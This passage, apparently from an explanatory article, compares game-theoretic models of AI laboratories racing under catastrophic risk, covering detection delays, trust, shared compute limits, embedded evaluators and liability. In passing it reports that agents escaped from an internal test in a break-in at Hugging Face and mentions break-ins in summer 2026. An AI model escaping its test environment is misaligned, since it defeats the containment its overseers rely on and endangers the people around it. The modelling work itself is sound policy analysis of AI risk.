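
Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators would help by reporting internal progress before release. Musk's version of a slowdown, in which companies continue their research but withhold the results, would instead widen the gap between their public and internal models, so each company would know less about the others' progress.

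In the model, an AI system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because the agents escaped from an internal test. Unreleased systems may therefore be a bigger problem than these figures suggest.

### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that two companies move at full speed until they stop for good, and that only further development is dangerous. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where more progress would be too risky even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

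If the news takes time to arrive, the company that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. With a long enough delay, each company does better by continuing as long as the other does, so both may race until disaster strikes. In one version of the model, this happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With a hazard of 20% a year and the other values as before, the limit is ten years, so a delay of a few months would not sustain an endless race. It would still push development too far, because each company would prefer the other to stop first. When detection is fast enough, the expected excess is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

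Distrust can do more harm than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company might have a rival that will never stop under any circumstances. In their numerical example, racing is so dangerous that a disaster happens after one unit of time on average. If detection takes two units on average, their formulas give these results:

| Belief that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
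| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | An endless race between two willing companies becomes rapidly less likely as trust rises |

Companies need little trust in this example because continuing to race is nearly suicidal. They would need more if the technology were less dangerous.

Better monitoring can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. Suppose two companies each think there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If it takes more than about 2.3 units of time to detect whether a rival has stopped, both may stop on an agreed date, because waiting to check would be too dangerous. If detection takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting becomes tempting, and the agreement fails. Below 0.6, one company can risk stopping first, because its rival will soon notice and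 follow. Occasional inspections might therefore achieve less than no inspections, which is a reason to prefer evaluators with continuous access.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's model can also be used to compare racing with a common rule. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The rule requires all three laboratories to use the same share of their computing for capability research, set at the level that is best for them jointly.

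| Situation | Computing for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last figure falls to 4.1% if the laboratories also spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%. A share of 0.06% would not be a complete halt, because Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing would be more than all the computing it had at the start.

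Delay reduces the risk because safety researchers keep learning. Gan multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. The slow path reaches the final level 51 months later than the race, so the hazard there is about 1% as high. The total risk falls by less, because state risk builds up for longer at earlier levels. If safety researchers learned nothing, even the common rule would not slow development.

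All of these figures describe an assumed scenario, and those for the three racing laboratories are inputs, not results. The model also leaves out any danger after the period ends. If the race instead begins with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but there is much less risk to remove.

### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

Laboratories in Gan's model race for two reasons. Arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%. Each laboratory also counts only a third of the danger it creates, because much of the loss from a disaster would fall on its rivals.

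A racing laboratory will delay another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. The prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

However, the prize's share of the overall risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two shares average 65%.

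The order in which Gan removes the causes matters because they reinforce each other. Counting only a third of the danger has the same effect as tripling every gain from speed, including the gain from winning the prize. In the scenario that begins at 25%, the prize's share is 69% if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted danger is the more important cause on average.

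If one laboratory adopts the common rule's share of 0.06% by itself, its rivals still compete with each other, so they slow only by cutting their shares from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the laboratories could have achieved together. That laboratory gives up most of its chance at the prize and still faces most of the danger.

For a related reason, Gan expects the White House Accord to have little effect on the race. The accord may lead companies to spend more on safety, but each still gains just as much from speed. When every laboratory in Gan's model has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, they all put the other 75% into capability. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4.1% if the laboratories also had a common speed limit. Gan does not model how well audits work, so these results are a poor guide to their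 value in finding faults.

Laboratories would also slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own contribution. Real open releases fall short of this ideal because companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

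### Does a bigger danger slow the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about the effect of danger. In Tan's model, the first company or country to deploy artificial general intelligence wins nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both sides equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and deployment carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Going first is worth 100 − 200 = −100, while going second is worth −200, because the second side suffers the same disaster without winning the prize. Each side wants to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each side would lose 10,000 instead, going first is worth −1,900 and going second −2,000. The difference is still 100, so the larger loss deters neither side. Tan calls the conditions in which sides deploy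 despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

This argument assumes that waiting does not make the disaster less likely. If one side's waiting lowered the chance from 20% to 10%, perhaps because its rival no longer had to hurry, waiting would be worth −1,000 when the disaster is worth −10,000, much better than −1,900. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger, because the risk depends on the most capable system. A larger danger therefore deters racing mainly when one developer can make everyone safer by waiting. A clear leader probably can, but one of several evenly matched developers may not be able to.

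Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter developers, because the prize for winning remains. The pauses that followed the break-ins of summer 2026 are some evidence against this, though they were short. Tan proposes changing the payoffs through liability for unsafe deployment and agreements to share the winner's gains. Liability has to work before a disaster, since nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

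### Where the models disagree

| Model | Where the danger comes from | How companies can respond to rivals | What restrains them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Capability beyond what safety research can handle | By changing speed at any time | A large enough danger and prompt disclosure |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Further development | By stopping for good | Fast detection and trust |
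| Gan | Existing systems and further development | They choose one research share for the whole period | A common limit on research, or full publication |
| Tan | Deployment | By deploying sooner or later | Liability and sharing the prize |

The models differ most on whether voluntary pledges to slow down can last. Gan expects them to fail because each laboratory would gain by breaking its pledge. Fudenberg and Koh find that they can last, because a company that breaks its pledge may start a race that hurts its own profits. Laboratories in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so they can't punish a rival for cheating in this way. Real companies can change course within weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic here, provided the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

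The two models also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier because it lets companies advance faster without any risk. Gan's model has no perfectly safe speed, so laboratories use part of any safety gain to race harder.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies also know exactly how dangerous the next step is. Real developers may disagree about whether the hazard is 1% or 10% a year, and in the example above that difference determines whether they race or slow to the pace of safety research. A company that believes the lower figure will see no reason to wait, even if it trusts its rivals completely. Embedded evaluators could help reduce this disagreement as well as catch cheats, because they would see evidence from inside several companies and could give them all the same estimate.
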